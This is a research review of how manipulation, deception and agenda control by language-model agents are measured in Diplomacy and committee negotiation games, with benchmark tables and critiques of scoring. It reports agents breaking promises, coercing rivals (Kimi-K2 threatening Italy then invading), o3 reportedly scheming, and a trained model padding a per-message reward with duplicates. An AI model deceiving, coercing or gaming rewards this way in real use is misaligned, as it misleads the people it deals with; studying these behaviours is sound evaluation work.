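# Measuring Manipulation and Agenda Control by AI Agents in Multi-Party Negotiation Games

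## What are these games, and what counts as manipulation in them?

Negotiation games with three or more parties have become a common way to test how AI agents influence others. The agents are mostly large language models (LLMs). Software describes the state of the game to them, delivers their messages, carries out their moves and keeps a full record. Researchers can then look for manipulation by comparing what an agent told the other players with what it did next. Much of this work uses the board game Diplomacy. A smaller part uses committee games, in which parties with conflicting interests try to agree on a package of terms. The work also has a practical motive, because LLMs already take part in contract discussions and supplier negotiations, as *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues, 2026) points out.

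### The rules of Diplomacy

In Diplomacy, seven players each take one of the great powers of Europe before the First World War: Austria-Hungary, England, France, Germany, Italy, Russia or Turkey. Under Wizards of the Coast's *The Rules of Diplomacy* (2008), chance determines only which country each player gets. Thirty-four provinces on the map are supply centres, and a power may keep one army or fleet for each centre it controls. Russia starts with four centres, the other powers start with three each, and twelve have no owner. A player who controls 18 centres wins, but the surviving players can also agree to share a draw.

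Players talk for half an hour before the first turn and a quarter of an hour before every later one. They can meet in any pairs or groups, in secret if they can manage it. They "may say anything they wish", and no agreement is binding. Each player then privately writes an order for every unit they control, and all players reveal their orders at the same time. The game is called full press when players can exchange messages freely and no press when they can't exchange any. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) uses a full-press version built for language models, in which a model can write to one power, several or all of them before it submits its orders.

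Negotiation matters because of the support rule. All units have the same strength and only one can occupy a province, so a single unit cannot dislodge a defender. The attacker needs a second unit, possibly another player's, to give up its own move and add its strength to the attack. The support order must name the exact move it backs, so the support is wasted if the attacker moves somewhere else.

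### One turn, one broken promise

A position adapted from a diagram in the rulebook illustrates the rule. France wants to move its army from Marseilles to Burgundy, which a German army occupies. An English army in Gascony borders both provinces. An Italian army is in Piedmont, on the far side of Marseilles, and France has a second army in Spain. It is autumn, so supply centres change hands after this turn.

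France asks England for help in attacking the German army in Burgundy, and England promises in private that its army in Gascony will support the French attack from Marseilles. With that support, France would attack with a strength of two against one, and the German army would have to leave Burgundy. But England has also been talking to Italy, and when the players reveal their orders, the English army moves from Gascony to Marseilles with support from the Italian army in Piedmont. The French attack on Burgundy fails, one against one, so the French army is still in Marseilles and loses to the English attack, two against one. Every neighbouring province is closed to the French army, so it is removed from the board, and England takes Marseilles, a supply centre.

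France could have prevented this by keeping its army in Marseilles in place and ordering its army in Spain to support it. The defence would then have held, at two against two. France left the army in Spain idle because it believed England.

England's promise is a broken commitment, a stated future action that is missing from the speaker's final orders. The orders don't show whether it was also a lie. England may have planned the attack before it spoke to France, or it may have changed its mind when Italy made a better offer ten minutes later. The rulebook has an example in which Russia tells Germany that it will leave Prussia and then stays, and it labels this a lie. A researcher with only a log of messages and orders has no such statement of the player's intent.

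### What a third party changes

Two people haggling over a price can mislead each other about the goods or about themselves. When a third person joins the negotiation, any of them can also mislead another about the third.

The support rule rewards coalitions, so a player's prospects depend heavily on who sides with whom. The game's designer, Calhamer (1975), writes in *Introduction to Diplomacy* that the essence of good play is to be on the larger side whenever two or three powers attack one or two. Private channels let a player join several sides at once. Calhamer describes players who agree to everything anyone proposes before the first move, even where the agreements conflict, and choose which to honour only as they write their orders, so their partners don't see the contradiction until the orders are revealed.

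A player can also benefit from a fight it has no part in. Calhamer observes that early in a game of Diplomacy, two powers that divide the unclaimed centres between them grow quickly, while two that fight over them fall behind. Every player therefore has some reason to want its rivals to fight, and a well-placed remark may be enough to make them do so. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) sorts Diplomacy messages into eight tactics, including one that could not exist in a two-player game: sharing information about the moves of a player who is neither the speaker nor the recipient. This information may help the recipient or mislead them, and the absent player gets no chance to correct it.

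### Scorable committee games

Committee games use a table of points instead of a map. *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2023) adapts its game from an exercise for teaching negotiation. Six parties negotiate five issues about a project such as an airport, and each issue has three to five options. In an example from *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026), a reproduction of that work, one issue is whether a tower should have three, four or five storeys. A deal consists of one option per issue, so there are 720 possible deals.

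Each party holds a secret list of points for the options. The worth of a deal to party *i* is the sum over the five chosen options, at most 100:

S_i(deal) = s_i(a) + s_i(b) + s_i(c) + s_i(d) + s_i(e)

Each party also has a secret threshold, and it should refuse any deal that scores below it. One party proposes the project and opens with its ideal deal. The parties then speak in turn over 24 rounds, after which the proposer names the final deal. Another party funds the project and has a veto. The final deal passes if it meets the thresholds of at least five of the six parties, including the proposer and the funder. Only about 55 of the 720 possible deals meet this condition. If the final deal fails, each party gets what it would have had without a deal, normally a score equal to its threshold.

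The researchers can make one party adversarial by changing its instructions and its fallback. That party's fallback is worth more than 100 points, so it prefers failure to any deal, and it is prompted to "isolate one party by pushing for deals that you think they will oppose". Sarker and colleagues run a related game in which five parties negotiate over five issues with four options each. The parties take turns proposing deals and vote on every proposal, which needs four of the five votes to pass. One party secretly wants no agreement, and the same parties meet again over new projects, so they can learn whom to distrust.

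The point tables make these games useful for measurement. A researcher who has all of them can compute what every proposal was worth to each party, whereas the value of Burgundy in Diplomacy depends on the rest of the game. Unlike Diplomacy, committee games also give one party a formal right to propose. But in both of these committee designs the parties speak only in public, so they cannot make contradictory private promises as Diplomacy players can.

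### Persuasion, manipulation, deception, coercion

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), gives definitions that suit these games well, building on a taxonomy by El-Sayed and colleagues (2024). It uses persuasion as the broadest term, for any attempt to change what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons that the target can examine and reject. Manipulation bypasses the target's capacity to reason, either by exploiting biases or by misrepresenting information. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief. Coercion is not a form of persuasion, because it forcibly narrows the target's options without affecting their reasoning.

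The table adapts these terms to negotiation games. Its definition of manipulation focuses on information and includes silence, because a player can mislead by leaving things out.

| Term | Meaning in a negotiation game | Example in Diplomacy |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Influence through communication that changes what another party believes or does | England talks France into attacking Germany, by whatever means |
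| Rational persuasion | Persuasion by reasons the target can check | England points out on the map that Burgundy is empty |
| Manipulation | Influence that distorts, withholds or arranges information so as to undermine the target's informed decision | England warns France of new German armies and leaves out that England asked Germany to build them |
| Deception | Manipulation that causes a false belief | England promises support that it has no intention of giving |
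| Coercion | Narrowing another party's options by force or threat | England and Italy tell France to give up Spain or lose Marseilles as well |

Real negotiation freely mixes rational persuasion with coercion. For example, Calhamer suggests that England and France might jointly explain to Germany the advantages of a three-way alliance, then threaten Germany if it declines.

Definitions of manipulation differ on whether it has to succeed. Akbulut and colleagues say that every manipulative attempt does process harm, because it disrespects the target's reasoning, but that it does outcome harm only if the target changes its behavior and is worse off for it. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act is closer to an outcome definition, since it prohibits certain manipulative practices only when they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. If France had doubted England and used its army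 in Spain to protect Marseilles, a process measure would still count one manipulative message, but an outcome measure would count none. Outcome measures can also overcount, because a true and fair warning changes what people do too. For that reason, Akbulut and colleagues call their own outcome measure "persuasive efficacy."

Researchers also disagree about how to treat intent. In ordinary speech, a statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. In one widely used set of Diplomacy games, human players marked which of their own messages were lies. A language model's account of its own intent is not comparable evidence, so Duffy and colleagues compare promises with actions instead. A second language model reads a promise and the orders that follow it, and marks the promise as broken if the orders violate it or fail to carry it out. Anyone with the log can repeat this check, but it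 counts mistakes as well as betrayals. Neither method fits well for Calhamer's players who agree with everyone, because they have not yet decided what to do when they make their promises. It seems safest to call what this check counts broken commitments, and to use the word "deception" only where there is evidence of what the speaker planned or what the target came to believe.

### Capability, propensity and efficacy

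The question "how manipulative is this model?" runs three quantities together.

Capability is what an agent can do when asked. Duffy and colleagues tested it by having a model play a power that all the others treated as an enemy. They told the model to win the others over by a prescribed method, which in one condition was lying.

Propensity is how often an agent does something under given conditions. To measure it, the same researchers had models play France normally and counted how many of their promises the models broke. The rate may change with a different prompt or different opponents.

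Efficacy is how much the behaviour changes the target's beliefs or actions. In the experiment with the isolated power, each of the other powers kept a rating of the speaker on a five-step scale from enemy to ally. Efficacy was measured by how many of them raised their rating from "enemy" and by how many steps.

A model can score high on one of these measures and low on another. For example, it may lie constantly and convince nobody. In a study with human participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict success.

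### When the rules permit lying

Calhamer lists permitted deception among the things his game pioneered. The *Quick Start Rules* from the current publisher, Renegade Game Studios, also describe lying in negotiation as part of the game, but warn that a player who lies consistently will run out of willing allies.

People seem to lie rarely in these games. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) reports that deceptive messages about moves made up fewer than 1.7% of all messages in twelve annotated games between people. Yet players suspect lies more often than that. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) covers twenty-four games between people and Cicero, a Meta system that combines a language model with a strategic planner. The human players suspected a lie in 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero, but marked only about 4% of their own messages as lies.

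Diplomacy's rules allow lying, which makes it awkward to call a lie in the game manipulation. If manipulation is wrong because it subverts a person's autonomy, then a player who joined knowing the rules has accepted the risk and can discount every promise. The reply is that this consent is only general. France knows that somebody will lie at some point, but not that England is lying about Gascony this autumn, and the false belief affects France's orders just as it would affect a decision outside the game.

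That reply is convincing for capability, since an agent that plants a false belief in a wary opponent has shown real skill. It is much weaker for propensity, because a model that bluffs where the rules encourage bluffing may only be playing the game it was given. Showing how it behaves under other rules would take separate evidence. A low rate of lying is just as hard to interpret. Honesty is the better strategy most of the time in Diplomacy, so a purely selfish player would also keep most of its promises.

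### Three tactics that need no lie

Agenda control, selective disclosure and setting allies against one another are the hardest tactics to measure. Unlike lying, they can all work through true statements, so checking what an agent said may not reveal them.

Agenda control is a formal right to decide what the group considers, in what order, or when it votes. No player in Diplomacy has that right, and the nearest equivalent is informal agenda-setting. Calhamer advises players to suggest the exact moves they want others to make. If Russia is the first to bring Austria a complete plan for dividing Turkey, that plan will largely determine what Austria discusses for the next 15 minutes.

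Selective disclosure means telling some parties true things while withholding other facts, in order to change their choices. In the turn described above, England could have earned Germany's gratitude by truthfully telling it that France was about to attack Burgundy, while keeping quiet about its own plans for Marseilles.

Setting allies against one another means giving parties who cooperate, or might cooperate, reasons to distrust or fight each other. *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers* (2024) reproduces a case from the spring of 1901, the first turn of a game. France and England have just agreed to keep their fleets out of the Channel when France mentions that Germany wanted France to attack England and was probably trying to get the two to fight. According to an AI-written commentary, the message is a lie and France was the one who wanted to attack. But England replies that Germany had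 kept insisting on dealing with France first. On that evidence, Germany may have been setting the two against each other, France may have been turning England against Germany, or both.

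## How is a language model scored at Diplomacy, and how steady is the score?

A harness is software that connects a language model to a game. Duffy and colleagues released one for Diplomacy in August 2025, and a version of their paper appeared at AAAI, a large AI conference, in March 2026. Earlier Diplomacy systems such as Cicero needed special training on the game, but this harness runs ordinary chat models without it, including some small enough for a home computer.

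### From the board to the orders

At the start of each turn, the model receives a text description of the game. It lists every unit and the owner of every supply centre, then describes the model's own provinces one at a time. For an Italian army in Venice, for example, it lists the neighbouring provinces, includes the Austrian fleet in Trieste, and gives the shortest routes to the nearest foreign units and to the nearest supply centres that Italy doesn't own. The software computes these routes separately for armies and fleets because armies can't enter sea provinces. The model also receives its current goals, its private diary, all players' orders from earlier turns with their results, and a list of legal orders for its units.

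That list includes support orders for the model's own units but not for other players' units. The model is instructed to work those out from the map, so an order supporting an ally's attack is harder to write than one supporting the model's own.

The players then negotiate in rounds. All seven models write at the same time, so none can answer a message until the next round. Each model also writes a summary of the talks for its own later use, which must record what the players agreed, what it plans to do, and whether it intends to keep its agreements. Each model is told that it won't see the full conversation when it writes its orders and that anything missing from the summary may be lost, so a model can break a promise simply because it took poor notes.

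In the same step, the model updates its ratings of the other powers, which run from −2 for an enemy to 2 for an ally. Players tend to get worse ratings as their forces grow, so Duffy and colleagues compare the ratings a model receives with the average for all tested models at the same military size. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 stood out on this measure because it usually built a large army and still kept good relations with the other powers.

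Finally, the model writes its orders. If it takes longer than 30 seconds, or produces garbled text or an illegal order, the software prompts it again. If that fails too, its units hold their position by default, and in a negotiation round it sends nothing. A model that struggles with the format can therefore look like a cautious and quiet player in the record.

### Twenty games as France

Duffy and colleagues' benchmark always assigns France to the tested model and the other six powers to Devstral-Small, a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model that anyone can download. Each tested model played 20 full-press games, with three rounds of negotiation per turn and a final year of 1925. Diplomacy games vary a great deal, and keeping the seat and opponents the same removes some of that variation.

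A single number, the Game Score, sums up how each game went:

Game Score = Y_alive + SC + W × (Y_max − Y_win)

Y_alive is the year the player is eliminated, or the final year if it survives. SC is the number of supply centres it holds at that point. W is 1 if the player wins and 0 if it doesn't, so the last term gives a winner one extra point for each year left before the time limit. The reported averages reach about 41, which implies that years are counted from 1900, with 1925 entered as 25.

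Suppose France survives to 1925 with 16 centres. Its score is 25 + 16 = 41. If it instead wins in 1918 with 18 centres, it scores 25 + 18 + 7 = 50. The second sum uses Y_alive = 25 because, read literally, the formula gives 25 to any player who is never eliminated. The paper doesn't state this explicitly for games that end early. If Y_alive stopped counting at the victory, the winner would score 18 + 18 + 7 = 43. A win with 18 centres in any other year would also score 43, so winning early would earn nothing extra.

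Most of the points come from staying alive. France starts with three centres, so a France that survives all 25 years without gaining any scores 28. A win in the last possible year is worth 43, only one point more than finishing with 17 centres and no win. The formula doesn't include messages, so a model that finishes with 16 centres through good tactics gets the same 41 as one that persuades its neighbours to leave those centres undefended.

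### What the ranking can and can't separate

Duffy and colleagues list twelve models with their average Game Score and their rating on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one.

| Model | Game Score | Chatbot Arena rating |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41.2 ± 3.1 | 1451 |
| Kimi-K2 | 40.6 ± 3.7 | 1420 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39.5 ± 2.7 | 1409 |
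| o4-mini | 39.1 ± 2.6 | 1396 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 39.0 ± 2.8 | 1330 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38.1 ± 2.5 | 1316 |
| Qwen3-235B | 35.4 ± 2.1 | 1397 |
| Command A | 32.8 ± 1.3 | 1345 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 32.3 ± 1.1 | 1319 |
| Qwen3-30B | 31.6 ± 1.3 | 1329 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 31.1 ± 1.1 | 1349 |
| gemma-3-12b | 29.4 ± 1.0 | 1340 |

The benchmark separates strong players from weak ones but doesn't show which of the strong ones is best. All six models from o3 down to Llama-3.3-70B have overlapping ranges. For the gap between o3 and Kimi-K2, Duffy and colleagues report a p-value of 0.79, which means that two equally good models would show a gap at least this large in about four out of five such comparisons. The bottom five models, from Command A down, are clearly below those six, and Qwen3-235B is somewhere in between. The weakest model, gemma-3-12b, did little better than a France that survives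 but never expands.

More games would narrow the margins of error, but slowly, because halving a margin takes four times as many games. Benchmarking one model cost between $15 (Mistral-Small) and $250 (o3, about $12.50 per game). If the true gap between o3 and Kimi-K2 is 0.6 points, establishing it would take around 1,300 games per model, based on the reported margins. Those games would cost about $16,000 for o3 alone.

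The Game Scores correlate with the Arena ratings at 0.65, and Duffy and colleagues take this as a sign that the benchmark ranks models in line with their abilities. With only twelve models, the estimate is imprecise, and a standard 95% interval runs from about 0.12 to 0.89. There are also clear exceptions, such as Llama-3.3-70B, which has the lowest Arena rating of the twelve but scored higher than Qwen3-235B, rated 81 points above it.

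Even a much tighter correlation would only show that generally capable models play Diplomacy well. People who vote on Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own questions, and a model can please them without being good at deceiving a rival. If anything, the correlation is a reason for caution about treating the Game Score as a measure of manipulation, because a model may score well just by following complicated instructions and planning ahead. The part of the score that Arena ratings don't explain could also come from something other than manipulation, such as a greater readiness to attack or fewer illegal orders.

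### How far the set-up moves the score

The wording of the prompts has a very large effect. Duffy and colleagues kept the benchmark's prompts simple to avoid biasing the models' behaviour, but these prompts still favour a certain style of play because they tell each power to "expand aggressively" and avoid passive holds.

The researchers also tried stronger wording in the prompts, because many models left their units standing still. Under the original prompts, 58.9% of Mistral-Small's orders were holds. In the first rewrite, the researchers told the model to support its own attacks first and its allies' second, and holds fell to 45.8%. In the second, they described nearly every hold as a wasted turn, and holds fell to 40.8%. In the third, they claimed that holding never wins and called the units "conquistadors, not castle guards", and holds fell to 24.1%.

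With that third set of prompts, Devstral-Small playing France captured almost twice as many supply centres as before and won nine games out of ten instead of three. Ten games per version isn't many, but a jump of that size would rarely happen by chance. The model was the same in both conditions, and the quoted prompt changes covered how to move units, not how to talk to people. A researcher who saw only the win rates might have concluded that one agent was a far better diplomat than the other.

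Some models also respond to such prompts much more than others, which can change the ranking. *To Improve LLMs, Coach Them Like Athletes in an Arena* (Duffy, Every, 2025) reports that aggressive prompts turned GPT-5 from an easily beaten player into a serious contender, whereas Claude Sonnet 4 was strong without them. Every also reports that o3 led overall over 20 games as France against weaker opponents, but that a version of Claude Sonnet 4 with a longer context window was the best model on the basic prompts. The benchmark therefore seems to rank combinations of a model and a prompt rather than models alone.

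Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, found a smaller prompt effect with the same harness. They trained a Qwen3 model on Diplomacy and analysed how its behaviour changed during training. They then used that analysis to write ten hints for an untrained Qwen3 playing France. Its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65, but the spread also grew, from 2.24 to 8.06. The evidence for the improvement is weaker than it looks, because the paper describes ten games per condition but its test statistic of 2.91 fits twenty. If the spreads are standard deviations, ten games would give about 2.1, which is borderline. The baseline is also almost three points above the 35.4 that Duffy and colleagues report for Qwen3-235B. The versions or settings may have differed, but the gap is nearly as large as the one between first and sixth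 place in the ranking.

The score also depends on the opponents. Success against six copies of Devstral-Small, a small model, may come from exploiting its particular weaknesses. Duffy and colleagues describe two games in which Kimi-K2 behaved very differently. As France, it threatened an Italy played by Devstral-Small with war unless Italy withdrew its armies. Italy complied, and France later invaded anyway. As Turkey, facing a Russia played by o3, Kimi-K2 gave up Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire, although it could have defended itself. Russia took Constantinople, then captured Ankara and eventually eliminated Turkey. These are single games in which Kimi-K2 played different countries, so they don't prove that the opponent caused the change. But a benchmark with only weak opponents would not show how a model negotiates with a strong one.

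Weak opponents also make the strongest models hard to tell apart. Once most models win most of their games, their scores can differ only by the date of victory and a few extra centres. Duffy and colleagues suggest running more games or ending them later than 1925. Stronger opponents might help more, but they would make every game more expensive.

The benchmark scores models only as France. A model that plays France well might play Austria poorly, because Austria sits in the middle of the board and has to deal with several neighbours from the first turn. To find out, researchers would have to test each model in all seven seats, which at 20 games per seat means 140 games per model instead of 20. The ranking also doesn't show whether a model that rarely needs help as France can win allies when its survival depends on them.

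Models also make plain mistakes, and the game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of their orders. Most models made errors more often as they acquired more units, but o3's error rate hardly rose. This gives o3 a late-game advantage unrelated to its messages. Errors can also affect how other players see a model, since an ally who was promised support doesn't know that the order failed on a technicality.

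Yan and colleagues found an even more basic problem when they compared two training runs, one in which the model kept improving and one in which it stopped. The two runs earned about the same reward up to the ninth batch of games. They differed because only the model in the successful run learned to use the command that ends a phase of the game. The training reward also included a small bonus for each message, and the model in the successful run started sending duplicates, which would have made it look like a more active negotiator to anyone counting messages.

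### Replaying a single moment

Playing whole games is an inefficient way to test a small change. A lucky capture in 1902 can affect the rest of the game and may hide the effect of a new prompt. Duffy and colleagues therefore use a replay method they call Critical State Analysis. They stop a game at a chosen moment, change one thing, and run that phase between 30 and 120 times. Every run starts from the same position with the same history, so a difference between the two versions can only come from the change or from randomness in the models' replies.

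This uses about one eightieth as many tokens (the word fragments providers bill for) as the same number of full games to 1930. An experiment with 120 repetitions costs less than $10.

The researchers used replay to find which parts of a prompt help a model give orders that succeed. With Devstral-Small in all seven seats, three changes improved the success rate. One repeated the possible moves in a short list. Another left out the orders from earlier turns, which the models had tended to copy. The third explained support orders and added twelve examples. Oddly, support orders then succeeded about as often as before, and most of the improvement was in ordinary moves. This would have been very hard to notice in a full game. The experiment in which a power tries to win over six hostile neighbours also used replay.

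Replay shows only how a change affects one phase. A lie that wins over an ally in 1920 may look like a success, even if the ally finds out and takes revenge in 1922. More repetitions make the result more precise, but even 120 runs from one position don't show what would happen in later phases or in other positions. To learn how a model plays in general, researchers would need to sample many positions, including quiet ones that nobody would pick as critical, and run some full games to see whether short-term gains last.

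### Results for newer models

All the models in the table date from mid-2025 or earlier, and Duffy and colleagues added no newer ones for the conference version. As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a run of their protocol on a model released in 2026. Their ranking is best read as a record of how models from that period played.

CodeSOTA's *Diplomacy Arena*, an undated page from a company that builds test environments, covers models up to late 2025. It ranks Gemini 3 Pro first with 60% and o3 second with 58%; Claude Opus 4.5 has 57%. The page doesn't list the opponents or how many games each model played, so these figures are at most a hint that o3 was still competitive with newer models.

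The closest thing to a result for a 2026 model is in *Co-Evolving LLM Decision and Skill Bank Agents for Long-Horizon Tasks* (2026), which compares GPT-5.4 with an agent called COS-PLAY. In the paper's example, GPT-5.4 spread its units over three fronts, kept the same defensive plan in 14 of 15 steps, and stayed at five supply centres for 13 phases in a row, while COS-PLAY grew slowly to six. GPT-5.4 played poorly, but the example is meant to show what COS-PLAY does better, and one game is weak evidence of how GPT-5.4 would do over 20 games as France.

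*Symbolic Reasoning Frameworks Trigger Memory-Mediated Ecosystem Dynamics in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses another recent model, Claude Opus 4.6, in a variant of Diplomacy set in ancient China. The map has 27 supply centres, and a player needs 14 to win outright. Claude Opus 4.6 plays all seven states, each with a different persona, so the games can show which states or personas do well but not whether the model plays better than any other.

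## Does winning show that an agent manipulates well?

The Game Score does not take messages into account, yet people often treat success at Diplomacy as proof of skilled deceit, as they did when Meta presented Cicero in 2022. Meta evaluated only whether Cicero won. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who had played several games. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* quotes the Washington Post, which described the system as "adept at negotiation and trickery", and an editor at the journal that published Meta's paper, who wrote that AI had "mastered" Diplomacy.

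Language models got a similar reception in June 2025, when Every livestreamed *AI Diplomacy*, a public contest among 18 models, with seven in each game. In each negotiation phase, a model could send up to five messages, privately or to everyone. When it announced the outcome, Every wrote that the models that did best "learned to lie, deceive, and betray their fellow players". According to Every, OpenAI's o3 schemed against the other models, while Anthropic's Claude often chose peace over victory.

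This claim is true only if the winners deceived more than the losers and the deceit helped them win. Stories about winners can't establish either point. A model with a large army has more chances to gain by betraying an ally, so betrayal may be a result of success as well as a cause. And o3's low error rate would help it win even if it told the truth throughout.

### Taking away Cicero's words

To find out what talk contributes, researchers have to change the talk and keep the player the same. Cicero suits this test because its planner chooses the moves and its language model only writes messages to fit them. For example, if the planner decides that France will move an army from Burgundy to Marseilles, the language model writes messages that reflect that move. Researchers can therefore limit the messages without changing the planner.

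*More Victories, Less Cooperation* reports 180 games in which seven copies of Cicero played one another. In each game, three randomly chosen copies could send messages and the other four could not. The three wrote freely in 60 games. In another 60, only the parts of their messages about game actions got through. In the last 60, they sent random messages from earlier Diplomacy games, matched only for sender, recipient and year. These messages looked like Diplomacy talk but had little to do with the position on the board.

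The researchers then estimated how many supply centres a player gained from its type of messages and how many from its country. The best type, messages reduced to game actions, added 0.2 centres compared with random messages (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, the middling country, added 2.8 centres (2.0 to 3.6). The researchers put the effect of the country at 14 times that of the messages, but this ratio is unreliable because the interval for messages includes zero. Still, the low end of the interval for France is more than twice the high end for messages.

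Copies of Cicero that sent sensible messages therefore did hardly better than copies that sent random ones. This doesn't show that talk is worthless. With 34 centres and seven players, the average holding is just under five, so a gain of 0.9 would be noticeable, and the interval doesn't rule it out. The baseline was also random messages rather than silence. Finally, every recipient was another copy of Cicero. A message that would reassure a nervous human ally may have no effect on Cicero's planner, and in the games described next, people persuaded Cicero much less often than they persuaded each other.

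### Twenty-four games against people

For the second test, the researchers recruited players from Diplomacy forums and paid them at least $70 for a game of about three hours. Each of the 24 games had two to four human players, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. In total, people filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. A game typically ended after 14 movement turns of ten minutes each.

Besides the results, the researchers recorded each player's planned moves before each round of talks. Human players entered their own plans, and for Cicero the researchers logged the moves its planner had chosen. The players then negotiated and submitted their final orders. If a player's final orders differ from the plan, and another player had suggested the new move, the suggestion may have worked.

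The human players also marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a suspected lie. They knew from the start that a computer was playing, and they guessed which of their opponents were human. By the end of a game they guessed well, with an average F-score of 0.81 out of 1 (the measure penalizes both missed bots and false alarms).

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it held 59% of the seats and would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. With equal chances, it would win 20 or more games in only about one in a hundred such series. It is fairer to compare Cicero with people playing the same country, and Cicero finished with more supply centres on average in all seven countries.

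| Country | Average centres, people | Average centres, Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| Austria | 1.0 | 7.9 |
| England | 2.4 | 3.8 |
| France | 6.7 | 7.7 |
| Germany | 4.7 | 6.3 |
| Italy | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Russia | 3.3 | 5.5 |
| Turkey | 1.1 | 6.9 |

Some of these averages are based on very few people. Only five played England, for instance, while 14 played France. The gap also ranges from almost seven centres for Austria to practically none for Italy.

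Cicero usually beat human players, even though people broke their promises more often and had more success in talking others into moves, by the researchers' measures. This suggests that Cicero did not win by manipulation. Many players also found it hard to work with. In a survey with 42 responses, 52% disagreed that they had been able to make plans with the AIs, compared with 31% for plans with other players.

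The set-up may make Cicero look less persuasive than it could be, since people who know they are dealing with a machine may discount its messages. It may also make persuasion look less valuable than it is in a slower game. With ten minutes per turn and up to six opponents to answer, a human player has little time to prepare a betrayal carefully. People sent about 107 messages each per game, compared with about 205 for each Cicero.

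A more direct test would let Cicero play against people with its messages reduced to game actions. The researchers outline a follow-up of this kind with five to ten games. If Cicero kept winning five games out of six, its conversation could hardly be the reason. But even ten games would be too few to detect anything except a very large drop in its win rate, because a player with a true win rate of five in six would still win seven or fewer out of ten more than a fifth of the time.

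### Language models with and without messages

Results for Cicero may not apply to ordinary chat models, which have no separate planner. The same model reads the board, writes the messages and chooses the orders, so writing messages could help or harm its play in ways that Cicero's design prevents.

Duffy and colleagues compared o3 with Kimi-K2 in games with and without messages. Without messages, o3 scored 3.1 points more (p = 0.021), but with messages its lead was only 0.65 points (p = 0.79). If o3 owed its lead to scheming, the lead should have grown when it could send messages, but it shrank. The change of about 2.5 points could easily be chance, since the two p-values imply a standard error of nearly three points, so it is weak evidence that Kimi-K2 made up the difference by negotiating better. The comparison does show that o3 can beat Kimi-K2 without sending any messages.

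*SPIN-Bench* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a collection of planning and social tasks for language models, made the same comparison in games where two to five agents split the seven countries. In the four-agent game, the tested model played Russia and three other models played two countries each. The table gives the tested model's supply centres at the end of the game, first without negotiation and then with it.

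| Agents in the game | o1 | GPT-4o | GPT-4-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 → 15 | 22 → 18 | 16 → 15 |
| 3 | 20 → 10 | 15 → 18 | 6 → 13 |
| 4 | 17 → 10 | 15 → 17 | 7 → 8 |
| 5 | 15 → 4 | 1 → 6 | 0 → 1 |

OpenAI's o1, the strongest planner of the three, had fewer centres with negotiation than without it in all four settings. The other two gained centres in three of the four. Yao and colleagues appear to have played each setting only once with messages and once without, so the result from any one setting is weak evidence. o1's consistent drop is more interesting, although four drops would happen by chance once in 16 tries if gains and drops were equally likely.

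Yao and colleagues suggest that intense social interaction disrupts o1's planning, but their counts of orders leave room for another explanation. In the game with four agents, o1's moves succeeded more often with negotiation (85%) than without it (70%), which one would not expect if its planning were disrupted. But attacks on occupied provinces fell from 40% of its moves without negotiation to 16% with it. Perhaps o1 agreed to too many truces, or perhaps its rivals used the talks to organise against it.

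A separate game among six models fits the first of these ideas. Claude 3.7 Sonnet labelled the messages, and by its labels o1 was by far the most peaceful model, with about nine messages urging peace for every one urging conflict. The other players also accepted 67% of o1's proposals, compared with 37% to 48% for the other five models. So o1 won the most agreement, even though it also seemed to lose the most from negotiating. The acceptance rate is a generous measure, though, because it can count a proposal as accepted if the recipient simply doesn't contest it, and an offer of peace is easy to accept.

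Losing is also a poor guide to how well an agent manipulates. Yao and colleagues also had models play France against six countries that never moved, with no negotiation. Only o1-preview, o1 and GPT-4o won within 20 game years, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with nine centres. A model that can't beat passive opponents would probably lose a normal game however well it lied. These models all date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be much better at the basic moves.

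These comparisons are also a weak measure of one agent's skill because they switch messages on or off for every player. If o1 does worse with negotiation, the cause may be its own messages or what its neighbours wrote to each other about it. A cleaner design would silence only the tested model. Even then, the difference in results would reflect honest coordination as well as manipulation, since two allies who truthfully agree on an attack also gain from talking.

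### What successful human players write

Talk looks more useful in records of games between people. Li and colleagues studied 4,000 games from the website webDiplomacy, which the site's administrator selected because they had several experienced players. They looked for eight tactics in the messages: discussing moves, giving reasons, sharing information about a third player, building rapport, apologising, paying compliments, offering reassurance and expressing personal thoughts.

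Lying is not on the list, and any of the eight can be sincere or part of a trap. In one exchange that Li and colleagues quote, Turkey admits to having betrayed Russia earlier and urges it to attack Moscow and Warsaw. Russia does so, and Turkey's army in Sevastopol supports the attack on Moscow. Turkey used an argument and an offer of help that it honoured to win back a player it had betrayed.

A small language model, Qwen3-8B, labelled the messages. To check its labels, three of the researchers labelled 128 messages from another set of games. Their average agreement with one another was 0.678 on Gwet's AC1, a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Li and colleagues chose this scale because some tactics are rare, and older measures can give misleadingly low values when nearly every label is "no". The model agreed with the researchers moderately well on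 average, best on apologies and compliments and less well on personal thoughts. Random labelling errors tend to weaken measured correlations, so the true ones may be somewhat stronger than those reported.

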